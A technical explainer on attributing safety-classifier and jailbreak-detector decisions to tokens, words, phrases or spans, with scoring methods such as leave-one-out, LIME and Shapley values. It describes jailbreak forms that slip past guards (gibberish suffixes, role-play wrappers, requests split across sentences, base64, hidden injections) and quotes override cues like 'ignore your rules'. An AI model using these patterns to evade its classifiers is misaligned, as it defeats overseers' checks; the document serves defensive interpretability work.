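# Explaining the decisions of LLM safety classifiers by token, phrase or span

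## Safety classifiers and what it means to explain a decision

A safety classifier is a model that reads a piece of text and labels it safe or unsafe. Companies place these classifiers, which engineers also call guardrails, around chat models. One classifier may check the user's prompt before the chat model reads it, and another may check the model's response before the user sees it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, describes a guardrail as a function that returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's answer. Much of this work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model answer a request it would normally refuse. A safety classifier meant to recognise jailbreaks is called a jailbreak detector.

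A safety classifier's decision to block a text comes without a reason. An attribution supplies part of the reason by scoring how much each piece of the text contributed to the decision. These scores are fairly easy to produce, but defining what they measure takes more care.

### From text to label

Nearly every safety classifier computes a number before it gives a label. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation for a small jailbreak detector, includes two examples. "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and explain an unsafe action scores 1.000. The score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the malicious class, and it is compared with a threshold to determine the label. According to Mozilla.ai's page on the same model, *Prompt Guard 2*, the label is the more probable class, which is equivalent to a threshold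 of 0.5 when there are two classes.

Operators often choose another threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set theirs so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Moving the threshold can change the label of a prompt near the line, even though each word's contribution to the score stays the same, so it makes more sense to explain the score than the label.

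Probabilities are an awkward scale for measuring changes in a classifier's score, because they flatten out near 0 and 1. The usual remedy is log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of "unsafe". A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.99 has 4.6 and 0.999 has 6.9. Suppose that removing a phrase lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99. The probability falls by only 0.009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3. In the middle of the scale, the same drop of 0.009, from 0.509 to 0.5, lowers the log-odds by less than 0.04. Anyone computing attributions should use the unrounded output, because a printed score of 1.000 shows only that the log-odds are at least about 7.6.

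### The main kinds of classifier

Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder, a type of language model that interprets each part of a text using the context on both sides and produces a representation of the text instead of new text. Encoders are small and fast. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a recent encoder, Ettin, as a substitute that takes less compute than the large models used to judge responses. They argue that classification requires reading the whole input but not generating text. Some encoders can only read short inputs at once, though. Prompt Guard 2 takes up to 512 tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words), and Meta advises users to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel.

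Other guards, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Ai2's WildGuard, are generative language models fine-tuned as classifiers. They read the text and write a verdict as a word. Before writing anything, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, so a score can still be calculated. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes how a guard can turn the logits of a few chosen tokens into a safety score. If the only candidates are "safe" and "unsafe", the log-odds of "unsafe" are its logit minus that of "safe". *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) replaces the written verdict with a small linear layer, attached to a language model, that outputs the probability directly.

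Of the 18 guardrail models that *TRACE* (2026) evaluates, only Octopus, GPTSafeGuard and YuFeng-XGuard write out reasons as well as a label. A written reason is more output from the same model, and the label may or may not have depended on it.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes for each token. The chat model computes these anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a learned set of weights, averages the results over the text, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes more elaborate probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google has deployed.

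They also tested a cascade. A prompt counts as safe if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and unsafe if it is above an upper one, and a larger language model classifies the prompts in between. The cascade missed fewer attacks than the larger model alone, with the larger model handling under 10% of prompts. Anthropic's system also has two stages. Explaining a decision from such a system requires first finding out which model made it, because an attribution for the probe does not explain a label that the larger model produced.

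### Units and attributions

The prompt "How do I kill a frozen Python process?" has eight words. It may have nine tokens, counting the question mark, or ten if the model splits "Python" into "Py" and "thon". A phrase is a short group of adjacent words that forms a grammatical unit, such as "a frozen Python process". A span is any continuous stretch of text, including "kill a frozen", which is not a phrase, or a whole paragraph of a longer prompt. An explanation's unit is the piece of text that receives one score, and its granularity is the size of those units.

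Suppose that a classifier gives this prompt a 0.40 probability of being unsafe, just under a threshold of 0.5. An attribution by word might give "kill" a score of +2.1, "Python" −1.4, "process" −0.9 and everything else close to zero. The numbers are invented, and the scores are in log-odds, with positive scores meaning towards "unsafe". A single score for the phrase "kill a frozen Python process" might be close to zero, which would hide that its words push in opposite directions.

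Real detectors do flag prompts like this one. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran probes on the harmless prompts in the XSTest test set, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of them.

### Why this label, where the harm is, and why the chat model complied

A jailbreak might place a harmful request in the middle of a long role-play story. The story is the wrapper, the part of a jailbreak that surrounds the request. If a classifier labels the prompt unsafe and an unguarded chat model would have answered it, people may want to know why the classifier gave its label, where the harmful content is, or why the chat model would have complied. Only the first answer explains the classifier, but all three could be given by highlighting words in the prompt, which is probably why people so often confuse them.

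People can judge where the harmful content in a text lies by reading it against a policy, without running a classifier, but they may well disagree. Jeon and colleagues had seven automated judges label about 563,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Agreement was 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.095 for attacks that split a request into innocent-looking parts. Judges that disagree about whether a response is harmful are also unlikely to agree on which sentence makes it harmful.

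A classifier's decision may rest on words other than the harmful ones, and sometimes it should. A jailbreak detector is supposed to notice the text wrapped around a request, such as a role-play story. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that terms referring to company policy and to the developers' alignment goals feature strongly in jailbreaks, though the terms themselves are harmless. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this job differs from judging content. Prompt Guard 2, a jailbreak detector, caught 36.7% of plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard, a content classifier, caught 97.4%. On jailbreaks the order reversed, with 48.5% for Prompt Guard 2 and 28.9% for Llama Guard. Highlights on a role-play story are therefore what one would hope for from Prompt Guard 2, but in Llama Guard they would be a reason to look closer.

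Explaining a safety classifier's decision is different from explaining why a chat model complied, because the chat model is a different model. Token Highlighter, a method that the *SoK* survey covers, uses gradients to measure how much each token of a prompt affects the chat model's tendency to begin with agreement. Its output looks just like an attribution for a classifier. Explanations of probes are even easier to mistake for explanations of the chat model, because probes read the chat model's own activations. Fomin says explicitly that feature contributions show which patterns the classifier detects, but not whether the model would comply or refuse. Refusals can also be mistaken for a classifier's decisions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines chat models that reject harmless prompts because of position, particular tokens or topic, with no separate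 classifier involved.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people think the evidence is. Ideally it is both, but it can have either property without the other.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines a simple detector that reads responses and decides whether a jailbreak succeeded. The detector adds up weights for words and short word sequences, so the weights explain its decisions about as faithfully as any explanation could. None of the 50 features that count most towards "jailbreak" is a harm-related term, and about a third are words and phrases common in instructional writing, such as "start by" and "here are". A faithful explanation of this detector therefore highlights "here are" rather than the dangerous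 part of the response, which a human reader would point to. This highlight correctly reveals a flaw in the classifier, though it looks like a mistake by the explanation method.

Probes can behave the same way, as Wang and colleagues showed. They trained simple probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, with accuracy above 98%. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread" and the correct label became "safe". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had scored 99.5% on the original prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, labeled only 20.6% of the cleaned versions correctly, so it flagged about four in five harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content in other sentence patterns, accuracy rose to 96.0%.

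So the probe depended heavily on the request's phrasing, whereas a reader would point to the word "bomb". This result may not generalize to other probes. Each probe here learned from one malicious and one benign dataset, with at most 500 examples from each, so any difference in phrasing between the two was an easy cue. The Gemini probes' training data included harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so those probes may rely less on phrasing.

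An explanation can also look right without reflecting how the classifier reached its verdict. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested Latent Policy Guard, a classifier that receives a set of written rules along with the case to judge. It identified the governing clause correctly 91 to 95% of the time, but when they replaced that clause with its permissive counterpart, the verdict barely changed. People can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but testing its faithfulness requires an intervention, such as deleting the highlighted words and scoring the text again.

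### The size of the decision and the size of the explanation

Depending on the safety classifier, one decision may cover a token, a whole prompt or response, or a conversation. The explanation can use a different unit of text. For example, individual words can explain the label for a long prompt, while a decision at a single token may need a whole paragraph of the text to explain it.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming classifier that labels every token of a response as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial while the chat model is still writing. The tokens labeled unsafe aren't necessarily the ones that explain the decision, because a streaming guard's score usually depends on far more than the current token. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, the score at position t is a function of the prompt and the entire response up to t. If the label first becomes "unsafe" at the fortieth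 token, that is where the evidence became sufficient, but the words responsible may be at the fifth token or in the prompt.

Training can blur the position further. Cunningham and colleagues train a probe to score every token, but their labels apply to whole exchanges, and during training they average the logits over a window of consecutive tokens so that one stray spike cannot condemn the text. (Developers can also train a classifier to mark its own evidence, which is a different task.)

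Decisions about longer texts often come from combining smaller ones. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming guards that count a text as unsafe if they trigger anywhere in it. To rank conversations by risk, *SafeDream* (2026) runs each guard on every turn separately and takes the highest score. A single turn therefore sets the score for the whole conversation, and an explanation should identify that turn first, then the phrases within it. Deleting the turn lowers the conversation's score only to that of the next-highest turn. The same applies when an operator splits a long prompt into segments for Prompt Guard 2 and blocks the prompt if any segment is flagged.

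### Who uses these explanations

A reviewer of blocked prompts has to decide whether a block was right, perhaps after a complaint, and may have several pages of text to read. Reviewers probably want a passage short enough to read quickly and long enough to make sense by itself, along with some sign of how close the score was to the threshold, though this is inferred from the job and not from a study of reviewers. Knowing where the harmful content is may be enough to judge the prompt. To report that the classifier blocked it for a bad reason, the reviewer needs a faithful explanation, because highlighting the most alarming phrase could hide the error.

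Developers debugging a classifier care more about recurring causes of error than about any single prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). The false positive rate of IBM's Granite guard rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%, while ShieldGemma had no false positives. The counts are small (about 2 and 12 prompts for Granite), but they suggest that trigger words cause the errors, and an attribution for each false positive could show which ones.

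Finding a bad cue does not guarantee that removing it will fix the classifier. Fomin looked for internal features whose weight in a probe collapsed when one training dataset was left out, a sign that these features had more to do with the dataset than with attacks. In the Llama-3.1-8B probe, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were of this kind. Removing them had little effect on the probe's overall ability to rank malicious prompts above benign ones, which changed by a tenth of a percentage point, because other features compensated.

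Auditors need to know whether a verdict follows from the rule it is supposed to apply. Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires companies to delete personal data within ninety days, and a company that kept it for four hundred. A guard flags the case correctly, but also flags it when the rule is replaced with an unrelated one or removed. Highlighting "four hundred days" would satisfy most readers, but it wouldn't show the auditor whether the verdict depended on the rule. To find that out, the auditor has to keep the case the same, change the rule and see whether the label changes. Even this test doesn't apply to guards with built-in harm categories, such as Llama Guard 3, because the rule was never part of their input.

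## Choosing the unit: tokens, words, phrases or spans

Any test that deletes or replaces part of a text depends on what counts as a part. Two people explaining the same label can get quite different highlights if one scores tokens and the other scores sentences. The choice also affects how much compute the explanation takes, because methods that delete text usually have to run the classifier at least once per unit, and a 600-word prompt may have 800 tokens but only 30 sentences.

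### Tokens

A classifier's tokenizer cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, which keeps most common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments. It doesn't rely on grammar, so it can cut any string, including gibberish. Anyone who has the model's weights can also compute token scores with little compute, because one gradient calculation gives a score for every token.

A reader learns little from separate scores for "Py" and "thon". *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's open-source toolkit for explaining language models, doesn't count tokens as interpretable units because they "often lack semantic meaning", and reserves the term for coherent segments such as words or paragraphs. But a classifier can still depend on a meaningless fragment, in which case the token's score is faithful but hard to use.

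The toolkit can score a word, phrase or sentence by averaging the scores of its tokens. One high-scoring token in a ten-token phrase adds only a tenth of its score to the average, so a long phrase containing strong evidence may rank below a short one containing weaker evidence.

### Words

Software cuts English text into words mostly at spaces and punctuation. ICX360 uses spaCy, an open-source library for processing language. Words are a familiar unit, and a developer can count high-scoring words across thousands of prompts to find the ones that trigger false positives.

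Scoring words individually can hide negation. In the harmless prompt "Don't tell me how to make it, just tell me whether it's poisonous," word scores might highlight "make" and "poisonous" without showing that the user doesn't want instructions for making it. Deletion can also go wrong, because spaCy splits "Don't" into "Do" and "n't". Removing only "n't" leaves "Do tell me how to make it", which reverses the user's request. Idioms cause a similar problem, as readers learn very little from a high score for "shoot" in "shoot me an email" without the rest of the expression.

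Some cues exist only as sequences of words. The word-weighting detector in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* flagged a clear refusal as a successful jailbreak partly because it contained list-like wording such as "here are". Separate scores for "here" and "are" would make that error much harder to spot.

### Phrases, and how ICX360 finds them

A phrase can keep a verb with its object and usually keeps "not" with the verb it negates. Finding phrases requires a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on, such as "frozen" to "process" in "a frozen process". The links form a tree, usually with the main verb at the root. A word and everything below it form a subtree.

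ICX360's procedure comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. spaCy divides the text into sentences and parses each one.
2. The program makes the root word a phrase by itself and measures each subtree directly below it.
3. A subtree within the maximum phrase length becomes one phrase. The program divides a longer subtree in the same way, starting from that subtree's own root.
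4. A second pass merges pieces that belong to one noun group, such as an article, an adjective and their noun.
5. The second pass also merges certain single-word phrases with a neighbour, such as a preposition with its object, as long as the result stays within the maximum.

The default maximum is 10 spaCy tokens, not counting punctuation. These tokens are close to ordinary words and are separate from the classifier's tokens. If a subtree's words lie in two separate parts of the sentence, the program treats each part as its own subtree, so every phrase is continuous.

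In the usual parse of "Tell me how to kill a frozen Python process," "Tell" is the root and "how to kill a frozen Python process" is a subtree of seven words. With a maximum of 10, the subtree stays whole, and the phrases should be "Tell me" and "how to kill a frozen Python process". With a maximum of 4, the program has to split the subtree, probably into "how to kill" and "a frozen Python process", which separates the alarming verb from the object that makes it harmless. Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose 10 for experiments on summarizing news articles, so it is a reasonable default for safety prompts, but anyone using it should check the phrases it produces.

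The toolkit also lets users divide the text themselves. According to IBM's *API reference*, the segmenter accepts a list of ready-made units and can divide some further while leaving others intact. Marking a unit "n" keeps it fixed, so the method neither changes nor scores it. This is useful when a guard's input includes a policy or template and an auditor wants to know which part of the user's text affected the verdict. To test whether the verdict depends on the policy, the auditor would have to leave the policy unmarked.

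### Sentences and longer spans

Sentences are easy to read and there are few of them, but they mix evidence with filler. A sentence that thanks the assistant, makes a harmful request and mentions a deadline gets one score, so the reader has to guess which part caused it. Sentence boundaries also depend on punctuation, which many real prompts lack, so a message typed without full stops might be treated as one long sentence.

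Longer spans can follow the layout of the text, with one unit for each paragraph, comment, retrieved document or conversation turn, so finding their boundaries doesn't require a parser. These spans are useful for a first pass over a long prompt, after which only the parts that scored highly need to be split into finer units.

Readers don't clearly favour one level over another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine learning practitioners two kinds of explanation for a news summary, one that scored only whole sentences and one that divided some sentences into phrases. Participants chose the finer version 56.2% of the time, which was not a statistically significant preference. This is weak evidence for safety classifiers, because reviewing blocked prompts is a different job, but it doesn't support the idea that finer explanations are always better.

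### ICX360's map of methods

Wei and colleagues classify explanation methods by the size of the input units and by how much access the method needs to the model. The units range from tokens and words through phrases and sentences to paragraphs and documents. At the lowest level of access, the user sees only the model's output text. In the case they call "dark-grey-box", the user also sees the probabilities or logits behind the output. Methods with full access can use gradients or attention scores, the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others.

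| Method in ICX360 | Access it needs | Input units |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Output text, or logits where available | Starts with large units and divides some of them |
| CELL | Output text only | Words or phrases |
| Token Highlighter | Gradients | Starts with tokens and combines them |

MExGen uses the phrase procedure described above. CELL searches for a small change to the prompt that would change the response in a chosen way. MExGen works top-down and Token Highlighter works bottom-up. This difference affects both the units and the scores.

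Wei and colleagues made their map for models that write text, but it also applies to safety classifiers. An operator who sees only "allow" or "block" is at the low end of the map. Deleting one word will rarely flip the label when the score is far from the threshold, so this operator will probably learn more from deleting sentences or paragraphs. An operator who sees the probability can detect small changes, and so has a reason to try words and phrases.

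The map has a third dimension, the size of the output that the method explains. This hardly matters for most classifiers, because they produce only one label. With a streaming guard, the user has to choose which token's label to explain.

### Direct requests

A direct request is a short, plain question about how to do something harmful. Phrases are a good first unit because the harm usually depends on a verb together with its object. Scoring a prompt this short again by word takes little compute, and shows whether the classifier relied on the whole phrase or on one word in it. Most of the score may fall on a stock opening such as "how to". That would be consistent with the results in *False Sense of Security*, where probes still flagged questions after GPT-4o had replaced the harmful content.

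### Nonsense suffixes

Some jailbreaks consist of a plain harmful request followed by a string of fragments and symbols that a search program has optimized to make the chat model comply. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a tutorial for the toolkit, runs a parser-based segmenter on one of these prompts. The segmenter returned four phrases: the opening verb, the rest of the request, and two blocks of gibberish. The parser had labeled one of the blocks as the modifier of a noun, as if it were ordinary English.

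Splitting the text into words was not much better. The highest-scoring "word" was several fragments joined by punctuation, and the two words that name the harm had the lowest scores of all 23 units. The phrase containing the harm also ranked last in the phrase run. These low rankings are unsurprising because Token Highlighter explains why a chat model (here Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) agrees to a request, not why a classifier assigns a label. The word and phrase runs also combine token scores using different settings, so only the order within each run is informative.

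When a prompt contains a harmful request followed by a gibberish suffix, it makes sense to separate the two by hand and score each as one span. The scores show whether the classifier reacted to the harmful request or to the gibberish. Token scores within the suffix may then help a developer, but a reviewer is unlikely to learn anything from them.

IBM provides a function that marks units without letters or digits as "n". This is sensible for skipping commas, but when a suffix is made partly of symbols, it can exclude some of the evidence from any method that works by changing the text.

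### Role-play wrappers

Role-play prompts are longer, and most of their sentences set a scene, so it is practical to score sentences first and then the phrases within the high-scoring ones. In a three-sentence example from the same tutorial, a persona and a task lead up to a harmful request. The request scored 0.318, the persona 0.208 and the task 0.183. These scores again concern the chat model's tendency to agree. They are lengths of gradients, which cannot be negative, so they cannot show whether the persona or the task lowers that tendency.

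Signed token scores give more detail. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) presents a detector that uses the outputs of a chat model's attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions. For each head, the detector measures how far the output at the end of the prompt points in a direction associated with refusal, compared with the same head's output on harmless prompts. It averages the highest of these measurements to get a score, Z, and flags the prompt if Z is above a threshold.

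A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens of the prompt, so Z can be divided exactly among them:

Z = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

Here Zⱼ is the contribution of token j, and n is the number of tokens. A positive contribution pushes the detector towards "harmful". The division among tokens is mathematically exact, but each token's activations contain information from earlier tokens, so a high contribution from "script" may partly reflect the words before it.

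Yin and colleagues applied this to a prompt that used a magical setting to ask for the full script of a copyrighted film. They ran it on three models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Tokens that named the request, such as "script" and "movie", contributed positively on all three. Some tokens describing the setting as a world without restrictions had weak or negative contributions, while other tokens from the setting had positive ones. The detector flagged the prompt on all three models, with Z between 3.07 and 5.36 against thresholds between 0.68 and 1.80.

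This is one illustrative prompt involving copyright infringement, so it can't establish how wrappers behave in general. Yin and colleagues attribute the mixed signs to attacks suppressing some heads while others respond strongly to the wrapper. They may be right, and they have separate experiments on the heads. But their explanation allows wrapper tokens to have either sign, so this example doesn't test it.

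Mixed signs matter for the choice of unit because the scores of different parts of a wrapper sentence can cancel out, as those of "kill" and "Python" did in the earlier example. Anyone who finds a wrapper sentence with a score near zero should check its phrases before dismissing it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

For prompt injections in web pages or product reviews, the best units are often the ones the text is already divided into. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating each review or user comment as one segment, which may be enough to identify who wrote the malicious text.

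When a document has no such boundaries, single words give too little context, and whole sentences fail if the attacker has put the instruction inside one. Jia and colleagues therefore split sentences by meaning. Their program represents each word as a vector and computes the cosine similarity between neighbouring words, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. It starts a new segment wherever the similarity falls below a threshold. The researchers tried five thresholds from −0.4 to 0.4 on 556 contaminated texts and chose zero.

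Dividing a document into segments can still split an instruction across several of them, none of which looks suspicious alone. So the program looks for the shortest piece, starting from the beginning of the document, that a detector flags. The last segment of that piece is where the evidence became sufficient. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, needs only six detector calls for 64 segments. It assumes that once a piece is flagged, every longer piece will be too, but a real classifier may stop flagging the text when more harmless text follows.

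Jia and colleagues wanted to find injected text rather than explain a detector. They found that ordinary detectors, built to judge whole documents, often missed contaminated segments, so they trained theirs on segments as well. Because of such misses, a low score for a segment that a classifier reads alone doesn't show that the segment was unimportant in the full document.

Sometimes a segment is suspicious because of the rest of the page. *WebSentinel* (2026), a method for finding injections in web pages, gives the example of a pop-up whose text doesn't fit the page's purpose. The pop-up is the right unit to highlight, but the classifier should be run on the page with and without the pop-up, rather than on the pop-up alone.

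### Requests spread over several sentences

An attacker can also split a harmful request across sentences that look innocent separately. One might introduce a material, another a container and a third a question about "combining them". Wang and colleagues note in their survey of guardrails that guards which read the whole text can catch harm that emerges from how its parts interact.

When harm is spread across three sentences, the whole group is a better first unit than any single sentence. This means deleting or keeping all three together, even when other text separates them. If the harm depends on all three, deleting any one could lower the classifier's score sharply, so each would get nearly full credit. If any two are enough, deleting one may change nothing, and all three would look irrelevant. Similarly, the effect of a phrase can differ from the combined effects of its words.

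### Where parsers break

A parser returns a tree for almost any input, so it gives no error message when it fails, as with the nonsense suffix. Several other kinds of text are also likely to cause errors because of how the tools work, but error rates on safety prompts would have to be measured.

In code, full stops and line breaks don't mark sentences, and brackets carry structure that an English parser can't use. Lines, statements or whole functions are better units, with comments scored separately because they often contain ordinary language. *WebSentinel* removes scripts, styling and repeated elements from web pages before analysing them, but an explanation has to cover everything the classifier received. If the classifier read the raw page, the removed parts may have influenced its label.

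Misspelling can turn one word into several units. If a user puts spaces between the letters of "poison", the software treats it as six words, and most people can still read it with one letter deleted. The whole disguised word should therefore be one unit.

Most spaCy parsers handle a single language, and the tutorial uses an English one. If a prompt switches to another language, the phrases the parser finds in that part may be arbitrary. Even a suitable parser may produce more fragments in languages with freer word order, where the words of a subtree are more often separated by other words. It is safer to split the prompt wherever the language changes and use a matching parser for each part, or to use sentences as the unit.

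Encoded text is harder still. Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, produces a long string without spaces, which a word splitter may treat as one word. Cutting it smaller doesn't help much, since removing a single character can scramble everything after it, so the encoded block should stay whole. If the block gets a high score, the classifier may have reacted to the look of the encoding without understanding the hidden message.

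You can catch most of these problems in a few seconds by printing the units before scoring them. The choices below are starting points based on the reasoning and examples above, not on a trial comparing different units across safety classifiers.

| Prompt type | First unit to try | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Phrase, with word scores beside it | One verb or a stock opening such as "how to" has nearly all of the score |
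| Nonsense suffix | The whole suffix as one span | A "phrase" is made of fragments, or symbols have no score |
| Role-play wrapper | Sentence, then phrases within high-scoring sentences | A sentence scores near zero, but its phrases have large scores with opposite signs |
| Instruction hidden in a document | Comment, review or paragraph | A segment scores low by itself, but removing it changes the document's label |
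| Request spread over several sentences | The related sentences as one group | The classifier flags the whole text, but no sentence has a high score |

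## Scoring the units

Once the units are chosen, a scoring method works out how much each one contributed to the classifier's score. Most methods do this by changing the text and running the classifier again. Suppose a prompt has d units, and let v(S) be the log-odds of "unsafe" when the text contains only the units in a group S. Then v(all) is the log-odds for the full prompt, and v(none) is the log-odds when no units are left. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values need only v, but they try different groups of units and combine the results differently. Gradient methods need the model's weights but usually take far fewer runs.

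Computing v(S) requires choosing what, if anything, fills the gaps left by removed units. ICX360 leaves the gaps empty by default. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having a language model fill each gap with words that fit the sentence, but found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement.

### Why score in log-odds

Suppose a jailbreak detector reads a prompt containing two largely redundant cues, "ignore your rules" and "you have no restrictions", and the log-odds of "unsafe" are 4.5 with both cues, 2.8 with either one alone and −1 with neither. Removing one cue lowers the log-odds by 1.7, which cuts the odds to less than a fifth, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Someone looking only at probabilities would probably dismiss both cues, even though removing them together lowers the probability to 0.27 and flips the label.

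Log-probabilities don't solve this problem because they stretch the scale near 0 but not near 1. In the same example, ln(p) moves only from −0.01 to −0.06. This affects users of ICX360, which uses the log-probability of the original output when the model's probabilities are available. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer log-probabilities to plain probabilities because they tend to be closer to a linear function of the input. For a guard already confident in "unsafe", log-odds should work better still.

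The choice of scale affects gradients too. The gradient of the probability equals p(1−p) times the gradient of the log-odds, and at p = 0.989 that factor is only 0.011. The factor is the same for every token in a prompt, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank. But it makes comparisons between prompts misleading, because prompts with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 get the smallest scores.

Log-odds also have a drawback, which is that a change in log-odds doesn't show whether a deletion changes the label. A fall from 12 to 9 gets the same score as a fall from 1.5 to −1.5, but with a probability threshold of 0.5 only the second changes the label. Showing the probability before and after the deletion next to the score helps readers see the difference.

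### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out deletes each unit in turn and records how far the log-odds fall:

score(i) = v(all) − v(all except i)

This takes d + 1 calls to the classifier, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. It needs access only to the classifier's score.

The method is easy to explain to a reviewer and works well when the evidence is in one place, but it handles redundant evidence badly. In the example with two cues, each cue gets a score of 1.7, for a total of 3.4, although together they raise the log-odds by 5.5.

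### LIME

LIME deletes several units at a time and then fits a simple formula to the results. It works as follows:

1. Make n copies of the prompt, each with a random selection of units missing.
2. Describe each copy with a list of numbers z₁ to z_d, where 1 means that the unit is present and 0 that it is missing.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Find the intercept b and the weights w₁ to w_d that minimise

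Σ π(z) · [v(z) − b − w₁z₁ − … − w_d z_d]²

The sum runs over the copies, and π(z) sets how much each copy counts. Each unit's score is its fitted weight. LIME needs only the classifier's output and takes n calls to the classifier.

Standard LIME uses thousands of copies, however long the text is. For models that are slow or expensive to run, Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed a variant called C-LIME, which uses ten copies per unit and removes at most three units from any copy. It weights the copies so that each number of missing units gets the same total weight. With the two cues, this weighting produces a score of 2.75 for each cue and an intercept of −0.65. These add up to predicted log-odds of 4.85 for the full prompt, but the classifier's actual output was 4.5, since the scores and intercept of a linear fit don't have to sum to the output they explain.

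C-LIME deletes little of the prompt at once, so its scores describe how the classifier behaves close to the original prompt. Reviewers usually want this, but the scores can miss repeated content. If a prompt repeats a harmful request in four units and any one of them is enough for the classifier to flag it, every copy still contains at least one, and all four units score near zero.

An operator who sees only "allow" or "block" can also use LIME by replacing v with 1 for "block" and 0 for "allow". The fit turns any flips of the label into graded scores. Deleting many units at a time, as standard LIME does, makes sense here so that the label flips often enough.

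### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a payoff fairly among people who produced it together. Applied to text, the units are the people and the log-odds are the payoff. Imagine adding the units to an empty prompt in a random order and crediting each with the change in log-odds when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The formula is

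φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The factorials count how often exactly the units in S arrive before unit i.

Two cues can be added in two orders. The cue added first raises the log-odds from −1 to 2.8, a credit of 3.8, and the other raises them from 2.8 to 4.5, a credit of 1.7. Each cue comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets the average, (3.8 + 1.7) / 2 = 2.75. The values sum to 5.5, the difference between v(all) and v(none). This equality holds for any classifier, and it is the main reason to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out when several units share the evidence.

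An exact calculation needs v for every group of units, which means 2ᵈ calls. KernelSHAP gets the same values from a weighted linear fit like LIME's. It forces the fit to match v(none) and v(all) exactly, and gives each other group the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. With nine units, a group of one gets a weight of 0.111 and a group of four gets 0.003, so copies that are nearly empty or nearly complete count most. If KernelSHAP uses every group, its result is exact. If it uses a sample, the result is an estimate, and another sample would give somewhat different scores.

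L-SHAP, the Shapley variant in MExGen, saves calls by changing only a unit and its near neighbours. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a range of two units on either side in their experiments and deleted at most two neighbours at once, which takes about nine calls per unit after removing duplicates. This restriction makes sense when related words are close together. But when an attacker spreads a request across distant sentences, L-SHAP never deletes those sentences together, so it has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out.

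### Integrated gradients and gradient norms

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. With access to the weights, one can compute the gradient, which measures how the log-odds would respond to a tiny change in each embedding. A single forward and backward pass gives the gradient for every token.

The gradient norm is the simplest score to take from it:

score(i) = ‖∇ᵢ f(e)‖

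Here e stands for all the embeddings in the prompt, f(e) for the log-odds, and ∇ᵢ for the gradient with respect to token i, and the vertical bars mean the length of the vector. A gradient norm is never negative, so it might highlight both "kill" and "Python" in the earlier example without showing that they move the log-odds in opposite directions. It also measures sensitivity to a small change in the token's embedding, which may differ a lot from the effect of removing the token.

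Integrated gradients deal with both problems. The method starts from a baseline, such as padding tokens or vectors of zeros, and moves all the embeddings in small steps towards their real values. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

score(i) = (eᵢ − eᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(e′ + α(e − e′)) dα

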